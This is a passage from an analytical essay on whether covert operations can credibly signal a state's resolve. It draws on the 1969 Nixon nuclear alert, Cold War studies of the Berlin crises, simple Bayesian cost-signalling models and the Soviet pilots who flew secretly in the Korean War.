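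The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), a memorandum dated 27 October, gave a fuller assessment. With help from military intelligence, analysts had been looking for any response by Soviet, Warsaw Pact or Asian communist forces. They found only a few measures unusual enough to consider, and most had a better explanation. One had begun less than two hours after the American bombers stood down, and only in the Far East, so it was probably a coincidence. Another fitted Soviet interest in High Heels, an American exercise that Moscow already knew about.

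Events in the Gulf of Aden show how hard the evidence was to interpret. On 21 October two Soviet missile ships on their way to an Egyptian port turned round in the Red Sea and headed for waters off Somalia. Three American ships had gone to the same area. But an assassin had killed Somalia's president on 15 October, and a coup took place on the day the Soviet ships turned round. The CIA thought the Soviet navy was probably reacting in part to the American ships, but within a local crisis rather than a worldwide alert.

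The analysts concluded that only one activity, whose description remains secret, seemed clearly related to the readiness test. Even that might have been a response to particular exercises or to tension in the Middle East. They saw no sign of acute Soviet concern and no reflection of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or in diplomacy.

So the Soviet Union probably noticed pieces of the alert and had no trouble telling whose forces were involved. Recognising the alert as a message was much harder. A training stand-down looks like preparation for war, but it also looks like a readiness test, and other exercises were under way at the time. The explanation the Pentagon had prepared for the public fitted what Soviet intelligence could see, so it could reassure Moscow as easily as the public. Press stories about a readiness test did appear after American warships suddenly broke off port visits.

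The demand was even harder to identify. Surveillance of Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam at least suggested a link to the war, but the bomber and submarine activity could have concerned anything. Moscow's best clue was Nixon's remark about the train, made more than two weeks before the alert began. To work out the demand, a Soviet official would have had to remember the remark, receive reports of the scattered military activity and connect the two.

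The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation of what the alert was meant to convey. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to fear a nuclear attack on North Vietnam, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, with which the Soviet Union was in a border dispute. Intelligence reports from the time indicated that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

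The Vietnam explanation has stronger direct evidence. On 17 October, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. But the purpose is still ambiguous even with access to the sender's own papers, and it was surely less clear to people in Moscow, who had none of them.

Secrecy inside the American government added to the confusion. A week after the alert ended, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird that its success was difficult to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". His commanders didn't know the objectives either, though he had asked them to suggest further measures. They resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others with extra vigour where it suited their organisations. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman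 Nuclear Alert*, therefore describe the alert as only "loosely coupled" to what the president had ordered. They call the result "the worst of all worlds" because the alert was both dangerous and ineffective. A Soviet analyst looking for Nixon's meaning in the details would partly have been interpreting choices made by officers who did not know what he meant.

The evidence that the message failed is good but incomplete. The CIA wrote its memorandum three days before the alert ended and only a day after the date set for the airborne flights over Alaska. The agency could report only what American intelligence saw and heard. Soviet leaders who understood the message but thought Nixon was bluffing might have behaved the same way as leaders who never noticed it. Only records of what they said to each other could show which was the case, and so far historians have found little in those records to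 suggest that Moscow understood.

### What caught Washington's attention over Berlin

Katagiri and Min measured something close to how intelligible signals were to their target over a whole crisis. Between 1958 and 1963, the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside communist territory. Katagiri and Min examined which Soviet signals were associated with greater White House concern about Soviet resolve, here meaning willingness to use force over the city.

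The standard theory of costly signals suggests that public statements should convey resolve at least as well as military actions, because they tie a leader's hands, and that private statements should convey it least well. Katagiri and Min expected a different order because officials have too much to read. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 public Soviet items on Berlin, but the National Security Council, which also had to deal with the rest of the world, explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of 172 meetings. Public statements also address several audiences at once, so they send mixed messages, while a private statement can address one government and stay focused on the issue.

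To test this, they assembled four bodies of evidence:

- **White House assessments:** 3,726 declassified documents from the Eisenhower and Kennedy presidential libraries.
- **Private statements:** 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from American diplomats in Moscow, Bonn and Berlin.
- **Public statements:** 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases.
- **Material actions:** 91 hostile events reported in the *New York Times*, of which 81 were cases of communist forces stopping or detaining military convoys and transports. The rest included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

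The researchers split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified a sample by hand, according to whether each passage expressed Soviet resolve or, in White House papers, a perception of it. They trained a statistical model on this sample to classify the rest. They then compared the number of signals each week with the number of White House documents showing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week.

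The table gives estimates from their April 2018 manuscript, counting only statements by senior Soviet officials. Each figure is the change in the number of White House documents associated with one additional signal, as a percentage of the weekly average. The ranges cover models with and without controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

| One additional signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
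|---|---|---|
| Material action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private statement | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Material actions ranked first, private statements second and public statements last. The estimates for public statements were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more than private ones in how much hostility they expressed, with a variance of 0.029 against 0.019. That remained true in the most dangerous months of 1961, although those months contain too few weeks to estimate the effects separately.

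All of these effects are small. Even in the long run, three more hostile actions were associated with only about one more White House document. Katagiri and Min take this as a sign that signals travel inefficiently through a busy government.

The ranking calls for caution. The analysis treats signals and White House concern that occur close together as cause and effect, but a tense week could produce more of both. Diplomats also chose which private statements to report to Washington, while the monitoring service collected public statements in bulk, so some of the advantage of private statements may come from that selection. Framel (2023) reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Assessing Credibility*, a master's thesis based on a close reading of one case, the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to convey their interests both publicly and privately, and neither kind of signal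 consistently overrode the other. Each leader nevertheless thought his adversary's private messages were closer to the adversary's real beliefs.

The Berlin study does not test covert action directly, because all 91 of its actions appeared in a newspaper and its private signals are words. A covert operation is physical and relatively rare, like those actions, which ought to help it stand out. But it has no public sponsor, and it lacks the precision that Katagiri and Min think makes private words effective. Their results therefore support the idea that leaders pay attention to actions, but do not show that leaders can interpret an action whose sponsor denies it. Katagiri and Min also measured whether American officials saw resolve, not whether the officials correctly recognised an intended message.

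### How a target can tell that it is a signal at all

Most covert operations have a practical purpose. Weapons help rebels fight and sabotage delays a programme, so a target can explain either one without assuming it is a signal. This difficulty underlies O'Rourke's question about how states are supposed to decipher covert signals.

The target can draw the simplest inference about resolve without recognising a message. A Soviet analyst counting arms shipments to Afghanistan could have drawn it whatever Washington meant him to think. He might even have trusted the shipments more if he believed that nobody had arranged them for his benefit, because a bluffing state is careful about what its rivals see. O'Rourke's question therefore does not refute Carson and Yarhi-Milo's basic claim, but it is a much stronger objection to the idea that a covert operation can work as a warning. A target that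 sees only damage will repair it and improve its security, but has no reason to change the policy that the sponsor dislikes.

To recognise a warning, the target can look for features that would make little sense if the sponsor wanted only the practical result. The *Washington Post* reported, for instance, that in 2016 American operators placed code in Russian systems where Russia "was bound to find" it. A saboteur would normally hide such code. Suppose a state would leave a conspicuous trace 60% of the time if it were sending a warning, and 10% of the time if it wanted only the damage. A target that initially put the chance of a warning at 20% should raise it to 60% when it finds the trace.

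The same trace has much less effect on a target that did not expect a warning. If the target first put the chance of a warning at 5%, it should raise that only to 24%, and the most likely explanation is still that the sponsor was careless. Katagiri and Min review psychological research suggesting that real officials may adjust their estimates even less, because they tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Some of those beliefs are about their own side. In 1973 Brezhnev knew he was not about to enter the war, so he had no reason to expect a warning against entering it. The Americans did not know that, and could not see how strange their alert would look to him.

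Repetition can overcome such doubts. If the target that started at 5% finds a second trace, equally strong and independent of the first, its estimate should reach 65%. A long arms programme gives a rival many more chances to find such evidence than a single act of sabotage does. The rival may notice, for example, that shipments increase each time it sends more troops. The 1969 alert lasted less than three weeks, and American forces would also have taken most of its early measures in a genuine readiness test, so seeing more of them would not have helped Moscow much.

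Physical clues are even worse at conveying a demand, and the obvious remedy is to state it in words. When Nixon met Brezhnev in May 1972, he asked the Soviet leader to "rely on what I say in private channel, not what anyone else tells him". Bluffers can use private words too, but this is mainly a problem for claims about how far a state will go. A bluffing state and a resolute one both want the target to know which policy to change, so neither gains much by misstating the demand. The words can explain the operation, and its costs and risks can then serve as evidence of resolve.

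A smaller problem with using words is that a state could privately claim credit for an accident. A state that did carry out the sabotage can answer that suspicion by mentioning a detail only the saboteur would know, such as which pump failed first.

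## When a covert signal is believed

A neighbour's ambassador may tell a government who broke the cooling pumps and why, but the government may still doubt that the neighbour would ever do anything worse. It has to judge how much resolve the secret sabotage shows. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can show resolve because the sponsor spends money it can't recover and risks retaliation, and its leader takes a political risk at home. O'Rourke argues that each of these could also suggest weak resolve. Covert action is usually cheaper than open force, less likely to escalate and easier to disown, so a rival might see it as the choice of a government that isn't very committed.

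The costs of a covert signal are supposed to deter a state that is only pretending to be resolute, so we first need to work out how large they have to be.

### The price that deters a bluffer

Fearon gives mobilising troops as an example of sinking costs, because a leader pays for it before knowing how the rival will respond. In the equilibria of his model, leaders never bluff with either sunk costs or tied hands. That result holds only if the signal costs the right amount, which a simplified version of the sunk-cost argument can show.

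Suppose a state is considering a covert operation that its rival's leaders will notice and correctly interpret. Let *q* now stand for the amount by which the operation raises the chance that the rival yields, and let *V* be how much the state values the rival's yielding. Let *b* be the operation's direct benefit, such as the delay that sabotage causes, and let *C* be its total expected cost, including the likely cost of retaliation or scandal. The state gains from acting if

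*qV* + *b* > *C*.

A resolute state has a high *V* because it cares a lot about the dispute. The operation separates resolute from irresolute states only if *C* is greater than *qV* + *b* for the irresolute state and less than *qV* + *b* for the resolute one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 0.5, *C* is 15, and the rival's yielding is worth 100 to a resolute state and 20 to an irresolute one. If the operation has no direct benefit, a resolute state will act if *C* is at most 50, and an irresolute state only if *C* is at most 10. Since *C* is 15, only the resolute state acts, and the rival learns which type it is facing. But if the operation also brings either state a direct benefit of 10, the limits rise to 60 and 20, so both types act and the rival learns nothing about which type it is facing.

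| Direct benefit | Most an irresolute state would pay | Most a resolute state would pay | Who acts at a cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | Only the resolute state |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | Both |
| 20 | 30 | 70 | Both, even if the rival is certain not to yield |

So an operation worth doing for its own sake is a poor signal. Many governments with no intention of going further would want to sabotage a hostile weapons programme if that set it back by two years. The rival can infer resolve only from the cost that remains after subtracting the direct benefit. In the example, this remaining cost must be between 10 and 50, and a direct benefit of 10 cuts it from 15 to 5, which is below the minimum.

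This is a particular problem for covert action. Burning money in front of a rival works as a signal because it is useless for anything else, but states usually have a practical purpose when they arm rebels or wreck machinery. In Afghanistan, for instance, an American government that cared little about the country could still have wanted to make the war more expensive for Moscow.

The first of two complications is that *q* isn't really fixed. A rival that knows both types would act learns nothing about resolve from the operation, so it becomes less likely to yield. With a direct benefit of 10, the irresolute state stops gaining from the operation once *q* falls to 0.25, since 0.25 × 20 + 10 equals the cost of 15. Irresolute states will therefore probably bluff some of the time, and the rival will give way some of the time. If the rival starts at even odds, and irresolute states act half the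 time while resolute states always act, seeing the operation should raise its estimate that the state is resolute to 67%. The signal is weak but still informative. It stops being informative when the direct benefit alone exceeds the cost, as in the last row of the table.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, find a similar pattern in a model of reassurance, where one side makes a sacrifice to send a private message that it wants peace. If the sacrifice is too small, aggressive players copy the message until it no longer persuades, and if it is too large, nobody sends the message. In between, aggressive players copy it just often enough to keep it barely persuasive. The model covers promises of peace, but the sacrifice behind a signal of resolve can also be too small or too large.

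The other complication supports Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument. The example assumes that both types get the same direct benefit, but often they won't. Suppose the delay to a weapons programme is worth 30 to a state that feels threatened by it and 2 to a state that doesn't. The limits are then 80 and 12, and a cost of 15 separates the types again, even though the sponsor had a strong practical reason to act. The rival needs to ask whether a state that cared little about the dispute would have wanted the same practical result, because if so, the operation is weak evidence of resolve.

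### Spending that a rival can count

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action "often carries significant expenditures of non-recoverable resources", which cautious states would avoid. O'Rourke replies that covert interventions cost less than open ones and that the government doesn't have to account to the public for what it spends. She argues that covert action is the better choice for leaders who worry that sunk costs could bind them to a commitment.

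The first point is true but doesn't show that the signal fails. A signal has to cost more than an irresolute state would pay, and it doesn't have to cost as much as a war. In the example, an operation priced at 15 does this job perfectly well even if an invasion would cost 500. A higher price can even ruin the signal, since at 80 the resolute state would stay out as well. (A rival may still wonder why the sponsor didn't choose something more expensive that it could have afforded, which is a separate inference about the choice of secrecy.)

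The second point confuses two things that Fearon separates, sinking costs and binding oneself. A sunk cost can signal resolve without binding the state. The money is gone whether the state stands firm or retreats, but an irresolute state would have kept it. This holds even if voters don't know about the spending. In practice, leaders may feel committed by what they have already spent, and publicity may strengthen that feeling. Secrecy would then remove some of the signal's extra force, but a rival could still infer resolve from the spending.

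O'Rourke's objection does hold for operations that are cheap for the state that runs them. The $300,000 that Washington gave the FNLA in Angola in early 1975 was trivial for a superpower, and almost any American government with a passing interest in Angola could have spent it. A poor state that spent the same amount would have revealed more about its resolve.

A rival also has to work out what the operation cost the sponsor, which can differ a lot from what the equipment appears to be worth. Old rifles from a warehouse may have no other use, so giving them away costs almost nothing. Front companies, bribes and safe houses may be expensive, but the rival probably never learns how much the sponsor spent on them. These hidden expenses deter a bluffer as effectively as visible ones, but because the rival can't see them, they give it no grounds for raising its estimate of the sponsor's resolve.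 A sponsor that wants credit for its spending therefore has some reason to let the rival's intelligence service see more of the operation than it would if it cared only about secrecy.

Quek also asks how observers should treat a state that commits itself to fixed costs over future years, if a cost is sunk by definition. Covert arms programmes are slightly different because the sponsor pays year by year and can usually stop, so each renewal is a new decision to spend. Suppose a resolute state renews a programme with a probability of 90% each year and an irresolute state with a probability of 60%. If a rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sponsor is resolute, one renewal raises that estimate to only 60%. Four renewals raise it to about 84%, assuming that each year's decision is independent given whether the state is resolute.

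A government may continue a covert programme for reasons other than resolve. Perhaps nobody in the bureaucracy wants to end it, or ending it would mean abandoning people who depend on it. A rival therefore learns much less from a renewal that happens by default than from one that follows a setback, when a less committed government would have had a good excuse to leave.

### Risking a worse reply

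The second source of credibility is the risk that the target or its allies will retaliate more forcefully. Carson and Yarhi-Milo write that covert action can look credible "because of its impact on the risk of crisis escalation". O'Rourke responds by citing Carson's own research, which found that states often intervene covertly to limit the risk of military escalation. If the sponsor chose secrecy because it feared a wider war, the rival could reasonably conclude that the sponsor will stop when a wider war becomes more likely.

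But covert action still carries some risk of retaliation, which an irresolute state can avoid by doing nothing. If the sponsor thinks there is a 3% chance that the rival will retaliate and inflict a loss of 500, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to keep the irresolute state out in the earlier example. An open attack might carry a 16% chance of the same retaliation, for an expected loss of 80, and then even the resolute state would hold back. Against a dangerous rival, a resolute state may be able to send a physical signal only because covert action is less risky than an open attack.

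Risk should also distinguish the two types better than money does. Spending a million dollars is the same burden for any government with the same budget, but a conflict should be easier to bear for a state that cares more about what the conflict is over. If retaliation would mean a loss of 300 for the resolute state and 500 for the irresolute one, a 3% chance of it is an expected loss of 9 for the resolute state and 15 for the irresolute one, which also has less to gain.

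The weak point is that all of this depends on what the sponsor believed when it acted. Suppose the sponsor thought the target had only a one in ten chance of identifying it. Its expected loss falls from 15 to 1.5, which an irresolute state would accept. Even if the target identified the sponsor easily and considers the operation extremely provocative, a sponsor that expected to stay hidden didn't knowingly accept much danger. So the target needs to know whether the sponsor expected to get caught.

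Deniability towards the rival therefore weakens the signal. The better a sponsor hides an operation from the target's intelligence service, the less risk it appears to have accepted if the service finds the operation anyway. Secrecy from the public weakens the signal much less, since the target's government can retaliate without telling its own citizens why. Public secrecy still weakens it somewhat, because a government that faces no public anger may find it easier to let the matter drop, and a sponsor may count on that.

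A target's record of responding to covert attacks also affects how much it can learn from a new one. If a state has never retaliated, its enemies risk little by attacking it covertly, so it should infer little about their resolve from each attack. A state known for retaliating faces fewer covert attacks but can infer more from each. A target therefore shouldn't treat an operation against itself as comparable to a similar one against a more passive country.

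Repetition adds to the risk. If each operation carries an independent 3% chance of serious retaliation, a sponsor that runs 20 of them faces a 46% chance of provoking it at least once. A state that plans such a campaign knowing those odds has accepted far more risk than one that tries a single operation. But the sponsor also learns from the rival's reactions. If ten operations pass without a response, it may sensibly revise its 3% estimate much lower, and operations 11 to 20 will then require less resolve than the first ten.

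A reckless sponsor is harder to classify. Some leaders underestimate danger or enjoy it, and will run operations that a careful government with the same interests would reject. Rivals learn that such a leader takes risks, which may be very useful to know, but this isn't evidence that the leader cares about the particular dispute. A leader who didn't understand the risk may back down once the danger becomes obvious.

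### Trouble at home

Carson and Yarhi-Milo's third source of credibility is domestic. They argue that when a leader faces serious opposition at home, covert action shows foreign observers that the leader is "more hawkish and risk-acceptant than domestic political rivals". A president who secretly arms a rebel movement over the likely objections of Congress is taking a political risk that a less determined president wouldn't take.

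O'Rourke thinks the same facts could support the opposite reading. A leader who hides an operation may know that it is unpopular and may intend to drop it if the public finds out. She quotes Richard Helms, a former CIA director, who explained that officials designed covert actions so that they "did not explode in the President's face". Designing them this way reduces the risk that is supposed to make the signal credible.

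As with retaliation, a smaller risk may still be large enough. The better evidence concerns whether domestic opponents restrain leaders' use of covert action. The political scientist Gregory Smith has found that covert operations are less likely under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress. This is hard to explain if secrecy frees presidents from domestic politics, but it fits the idea that presidents expect opponents in Congress to learn of an operation and punish them for it.

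An operation under divided government is not necessarily a stronger signal of resolve. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the president is resolute. Suppose also that, when the same party controls the presidency and Congress, resolute presidents would run a given operation 80% of the time and irresolute ones 50% of the time. Seeing the operation would then raise the rival's estimate to 62%. Under divided government, the two rates might fall to 60% and 15%, and the estimate would rise to 80%. But if both rates halved, to 40% and 25%, the estimate would still rise only to 62%.

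If presidents weigh the political danger and only the resolute ones go ahead, the signal gets stronger. If hostile legislators block operations by refusing money or threatening leaks, they may stop resolute and irresolute presidents about equally, and the signal is no stronger than before. The number of operations falls in both cases, so the total can't show which is happening. Smith's finding supports the claim that covert action carries domestic risk, but showing whether that risk separates resolute presidents from irresolute ones would take evidence on which operations presidents gave up and how much they had wanted them.

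Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument also depends on the leader having opponents who would punish him or her for doing too much. If the opposition is more hawkish than the leader, exposure might make the leader look tough, and the operation would carry a political reward instead of a risk. A government with no effective opposition and no press that would publish the story also takes very little political risk.

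These replies don't fully answer O'Rourke's point about exposure. A leader who accepts domestic risk shows that the goal is worth that risk today, but also shows the rival where the leader is vulnerable. If the operation would cause a scandal at home, the rival might be able to end it with a leak, without conceding anything in the dispute. The rival may have reasons not to leak, including fear of its own hawks. But a signal that is credible because of domestic opposition is weakest as evidence of what the sponsor would do after exposure, which may be what the rival is trying to predict.

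### Do leaders reason this way?

All the calculations so far assume that the rival considers which kind of state would send such a costly signal. It isn't obvious that real leaders reason this way. Quek observes that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs when they send costly signals, and says recent evidence on whether such signals work is mixed.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Israel. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, and compared them with members of the Israeli public. The researchers varied the situation that respondents read about to see whether particular signals changed their answers. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the two groups thought a state was.

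This finding supports the basic theory, since critics had doubted that leaders understand either signal in the way the models require. That sunk costs worked as well as tied hands matters for covert action, because a covert sponsor can rarely tie its hands through public promises. But the experiment tested these two kinds of signal in general, not covert action specifically. Its respondents also knew from the questionnaire what a state had done, whereas a cabinet may have only a hedged intelligence report.

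Doubt about who was responsible weakens even a costly signal. In the earlier example, a rival that was sure who ran an operation would raise its estimate of the sponsor's resolve from 50% to 80%. If it is only 70% sure, and would otherwise keep its estimate at 50%, its estimate should rise only to 71%. Leaders who distrust their intelligence services may raise their estimates even less.

The politicians also disagreed about how credible the signals were. Their judgments depended on their foreign policy dispositions, while their levels of military and political experience did not explain the differences. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues conclude that theories of signalling should stop treating the audience as uniform.

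A covert sponsor faces a practical difficulty because the same act can persuade one observer much more than another. Two ministers might see the same evidence of sabotage and agree that a resolute state would do such a thing 80% of the time. One thinks an irresolute state would do it only 10% of the time, while the other believes governments do this sort of thing constantly and puts the chance at 60%. If both start from even odds, the first should become 89% confident that the saboteur is resolute, and the second only 57%. Both are reasoning correctly from different views about how states behave, and a single act of sabotage won't resolve that disagreement.

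Officials disagree about public signals too, but a sponsor that acts in public can see more of the response. Newspapers report that the cabinet is split, legislators make speeches, and allies ask questions. Only a few people discuss a covert signal, and they do so in private. A sponsor may design its operation to impress a defence minister whose views it knows well, only for the prime minister to make the decision.

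The Israeli experiment gives no support to the idea that veterans of government judge covert signals differently from newcomers. This mildly complicates Carson and Yarhi-Milo's picture of officials who share conventions for reading covert action, since veterans might be expected to have absorbed those conventions. But the experiment tested whether signals were believed, and the conventions are mainly about understanding them. A veteran could be better at recognising that a shipment of weapons is a message without being better at judging whether the sender means it.

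### The people who never find out

A state that stands firm in public may gain a reputation with everyone watching, but a private signal informs few people other than the leaders who receive it. This limits what the sponsor can gain and changes the incentive to bluff.

The target's future leaders are the first to miss the signal. A new prime minister may inherit files about an old sabotage campaign, but someone has to retrieve them and explain why they matter. The earlier government may have left its conclusions out of the files. Or it may have privately concluded that the sponsor was serious but told the public that an explosion was an accident, and its successors may believe the public version.

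The sponsor's later leaders can be just as badly informed about what it signalled. Nixon, for instance, modelled his policy partly on Eisenhower's memory of a decisive nuclear threat to China in 1953, but the files don't clearly support that memory. A rival should therefore hesitate to assume that the next president feels bound by a predecessor's signal.

Even perfect records would not fully solve this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "type shift problem": standard signalling models give each state a fixed "type", but real governments change their personnel and individual leaders change their minds. The paper discusses whether the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the problem applies equally to threats. Suppose an operation has convinced a rival that there is an 80% chance the sponsor is resolute.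 If there is a 40% chance that a new leader will soon take over, and the rival would put that leader's chance of being resolute at 50%, it should estimate only a 68% chance that the sponsor will be resolute in the near future.

Patell and Guest call a second difficulty the power shift problem. How a state behaves under today's constraints may not show how it would behave if it became far more powerful. Greater power could raise or lower its resolve. A state that ran secret operations because it was too weak to act openly might become bolder as it grew stronger, or it might stop caring about the dispute.

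Type shift weakens public signals too. But a public commitment can outlast the leader who made it, because voters, allies and officials remember it and may hold the next leader to it. Far fewer people could do that after a covert operation.

Third states are the other large group that doesn't learn of a covert signal. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model is a useful but narrow illustration. Members of two groups meet in pairs, and each individual lives for two periods, receiving messages in the first and sending them in the second. Only the recipient sees a costly message, and nobody else learns that one was sent. The recipient carries into the next period only a possibly mistaken impression of whether the sender behaved peacefully. A player who sends a costly message to show good faith therefore earns no general reputation for it.

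If messages sometimes leak, however, later players can see whether the last leaked message led to peace or conflict, and they adjust. For part of the model's range, even when leaks are rare, a leaked success can lead everyone to cooperate permanently and a leaked failure to distrust permanently. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private channels are safer unless the public can be relied on to respond well to a success.

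This result offers only limited support for conclusions about covert action. The model assumes, rather than proves, that outsiders can't see a private message, and works out what follows. Its messages are also reassurances, and there is no reason to think that a leaked threat would have the same effects as a leaked peace offer. The further claim that private messages leave the length of a conflict unchanged also looks doubtful, since the proof relies on cases in which the sender attacks right after offering reassurance, which a rational recipient would expect. The model's simple point about memory, that evidence only one government has seen can't shape what other governments expect, still applies to covert action.

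That limits how much a resolute state would pay for a private signal. In the earlier example, the resolute state valued the rival's yielding at 100 and would pay up to 50 for an operation with no direct benefit. Suppose 60 of that 100 came from the impression that victory would make on other states. If both the operation and the concession stay secret, the rival's yielding is worth only 40, and the state would pay at most 20. An irresolute state with no such reputation at stake would still pay up to 10. The range of costs that separates the two types shrinks from 10–50 to 10–20, and a sponsor that doesn't know these figures exactly could easily miss it.

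Secrecy also protects a bluffer. If a state signals determination in private and then retreats, only the rival that called its bluff has reason to doubt it next time, whereas a public retreat would give every observer reason to doubt it. The state can therefore try again elsewhere. A reputation for honesty can still make private signals more believable within a long rivalry, such as the one between Washington and Moscow, where the same services watched each other for decades. Between states that seldom deal with each other, the sponsor has much less to lose from being caught in a bluff, so the target has to rely more on what the sponsor spent and risked on the operation.

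## What the choice of secrecy itself conveys

After judging what the sponsor put into an operation and what it risked, the target still has to work out why the sponsor hid it. The sponsor may have lacked the will to act openly, or it may have wanted to keep the dispute small or let the target's leaders back down without anyone seeing. The right reply depends on the reason, since the target can press a sponsor harder if it lacks resolve but would be foolish to provoke one that was only holding back.

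### Compared with what?

Covert action looks more resolute than doing nothing but less resolute than open force. A rival can make both comparisons in turn. Suppose a resolute state does nothing 20% of the time, acts covertly 50% of the time and acts openly 30% of the time, while an irresolute state does so 70%, 27% and 3% of the time. A rival that starts with a 50% estimate that the state is resolute, and learns only that it did something, should raise that estimate to 73%. When the rival then learns that the action was covert, it should lower the estimate to 65%. In this example, secrecy weakens the evidence of resolve, but the state still looks more resolute than it did before the operation.

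Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that a target excludes open force from the comparison when domestic politics or some other constraint rules it out. In the example, if open force is impossible and every state that would have used it acts covertly instead, the rival's estimate stays at 73%.

O'Rourke questions how often leaders who act covertly are constrained from using open force. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American-backed attempts at regime change during the Cold War. She accepts that observers would have dismissed the possibility of open force against the Soviet bloc, where Washington feared a world war. But in most cases, she argues, American leaders could have invaded and decided that the stakes were too low. Policymakers understood that direct intervention was more likely to succeed in Guatemala in 1954 and in Chile between 1964 and 1973, but they acted covertly to limit the military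 burden, the expense and the damage to their reputation.

This is a serious problem for Carson and Yarhi-Milo's answer, because whether an invasion is "too costly" depends partly on how much the leader wants the result. Choosing secrecy in Eastern Europe revealed little about a president's resolve, because the danger of nuclear war would have restrained even one who cared intensely about the region. But if a president could have sent troops to Guatemala and didn't think it was worth the trouble, his choice revealed quite a lot. A target should therefore ask whether the constraint would also have stopped a leader who cared much more. It also has to know that the constraint exists, which may be difficult if it is a private warning from the leader's own party.

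O'Rourke's count also partly supports Carson and Yarhi-Milo, because secrecy can't be much of a sign of weakness when nearly all attempts are covert. Only 6 of the 72 regime-change attempts, about 8%, were overt. If a rival put the chance that Washington was resolute at 73% after learning of an attempt, learning that it was covert could lower that estimate only to about 70%, even if every overt attempt came from a resolute government.

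But a government that makes 72 attempts in about four decades probably makes some of them over interests it doesn't value much. If irresolute governments acted 60% of the time instead of 30%, learning that Washington had acted would raise the estimate only to 57%. The count therefore weakens the favourable comparison with inaction more than it weakens the answer about open force. The count covers only regime change, though, and a rival may know much more about a particular case than the overall frequencies.

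### The Soviet pilots over Korea

*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) interprets secrecy more favourably, as a way for rivals to limit a war. Hiding an intervention shields both governments from hawks at home. It also makes either side less likely to conclude wrongly that the other wants a wider conflict, because the rival's leaders see both the fighting and the effort to conceal it. Carson describes the result as a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint" (quoted in Winter-Levy, 2019, *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*).

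According to Xiaoming Zhang's history of the air war, reviewed in The Washington Times (2003), American aircraft dominated the sky over Korea until 1 November 1950, when Soviet pilots first attacked over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China.

Moscow eventually sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly or to operate anti-aircraft defences. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. The aircraft figure calls for some caution because it is the Soviet Union's own count. The political scientist John Schuessler recounts these figures in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a set of reviews introduced by Goddard (2020).

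Stalin wanted to be able to deny all this. Korean War Educator, a veterans' history site, quotes his order to keep Soviet aircraft from operating behind enemy lines, where the Americans might shoot them down and capture the pilots. The American military found out anyway. American Heritage published the recollections of a member of a small US Air Force team in Seoul, whose Russian linguists listened to the Soviet pilots' radio. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" existed between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, with Soviet pilots flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. (That was an estimate made during the war, while the higher range covers everyone who served.)

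Washington kept the secret too. An American reporter confirmed the Soviet pilots' presence in 1951 and a general admitted it, according to Korean War Educator, but both governments went on denying it. The US Air Force's official history, published in 1983, still suggested that the pilots were Chinese. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Soviet veterans began to tell their story in the Soviet press only in 1989.

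Washington could have embarrassed the Soviet Union by showing that its pilots were killing United Nations airmen, and a government that wanted a wider war would probably have done so. Moscow could therefore learn something from American silence. In his interview with E-International Relations, Carson argues that exposing an enemy's violation of a war's limits suggests that the exposer doesn't care much about those limits, while staying quiet suggests the opposite. To preserve secrecy, Stalin also barred his pilots from attacking in places where they might have been useful. The United States in turn kept its bombers away from the Manchurian airfields that the Soviet fighters used.

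There is very strong evidence from Korea that each side knew and kept quiet. Winter-Levy describes declassified records showing that American policymakers foresaw, and then monitored, casualties inflicted by covert Soviet and Chinese forces. But avoiding pressure from hawks at home was reason enough for Washington to stay silent, whatever it thought of Stalin's intentions. Showing that Soviet secrecy also worked as a message would require evidence that American officials took the concealment itself as a sign that Stalin wanted a limited war.

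### Restraint or low stakes?

Carson examines interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Schuessler reports that in 12 of the 16 cases, Carson's theory explains both what the government did and how it came to do it. In Spain, for example, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and adjusted its own to avoid encouraging hawks in France and Britain.

A target shouldn't assume that the 75% success rate, 12 out of 16, applies to every covert operation. Carson describes active combat as one of the most likely settings for the secrecy he studies. He also told E-International Relations that peacetime covert action and isolated raids that don't involve other major powers often have other motives. A government that discovers a single act of sabotage in peacetime therefore has less reason to see the secrecy as a sign that its rival wants to contain a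 war.

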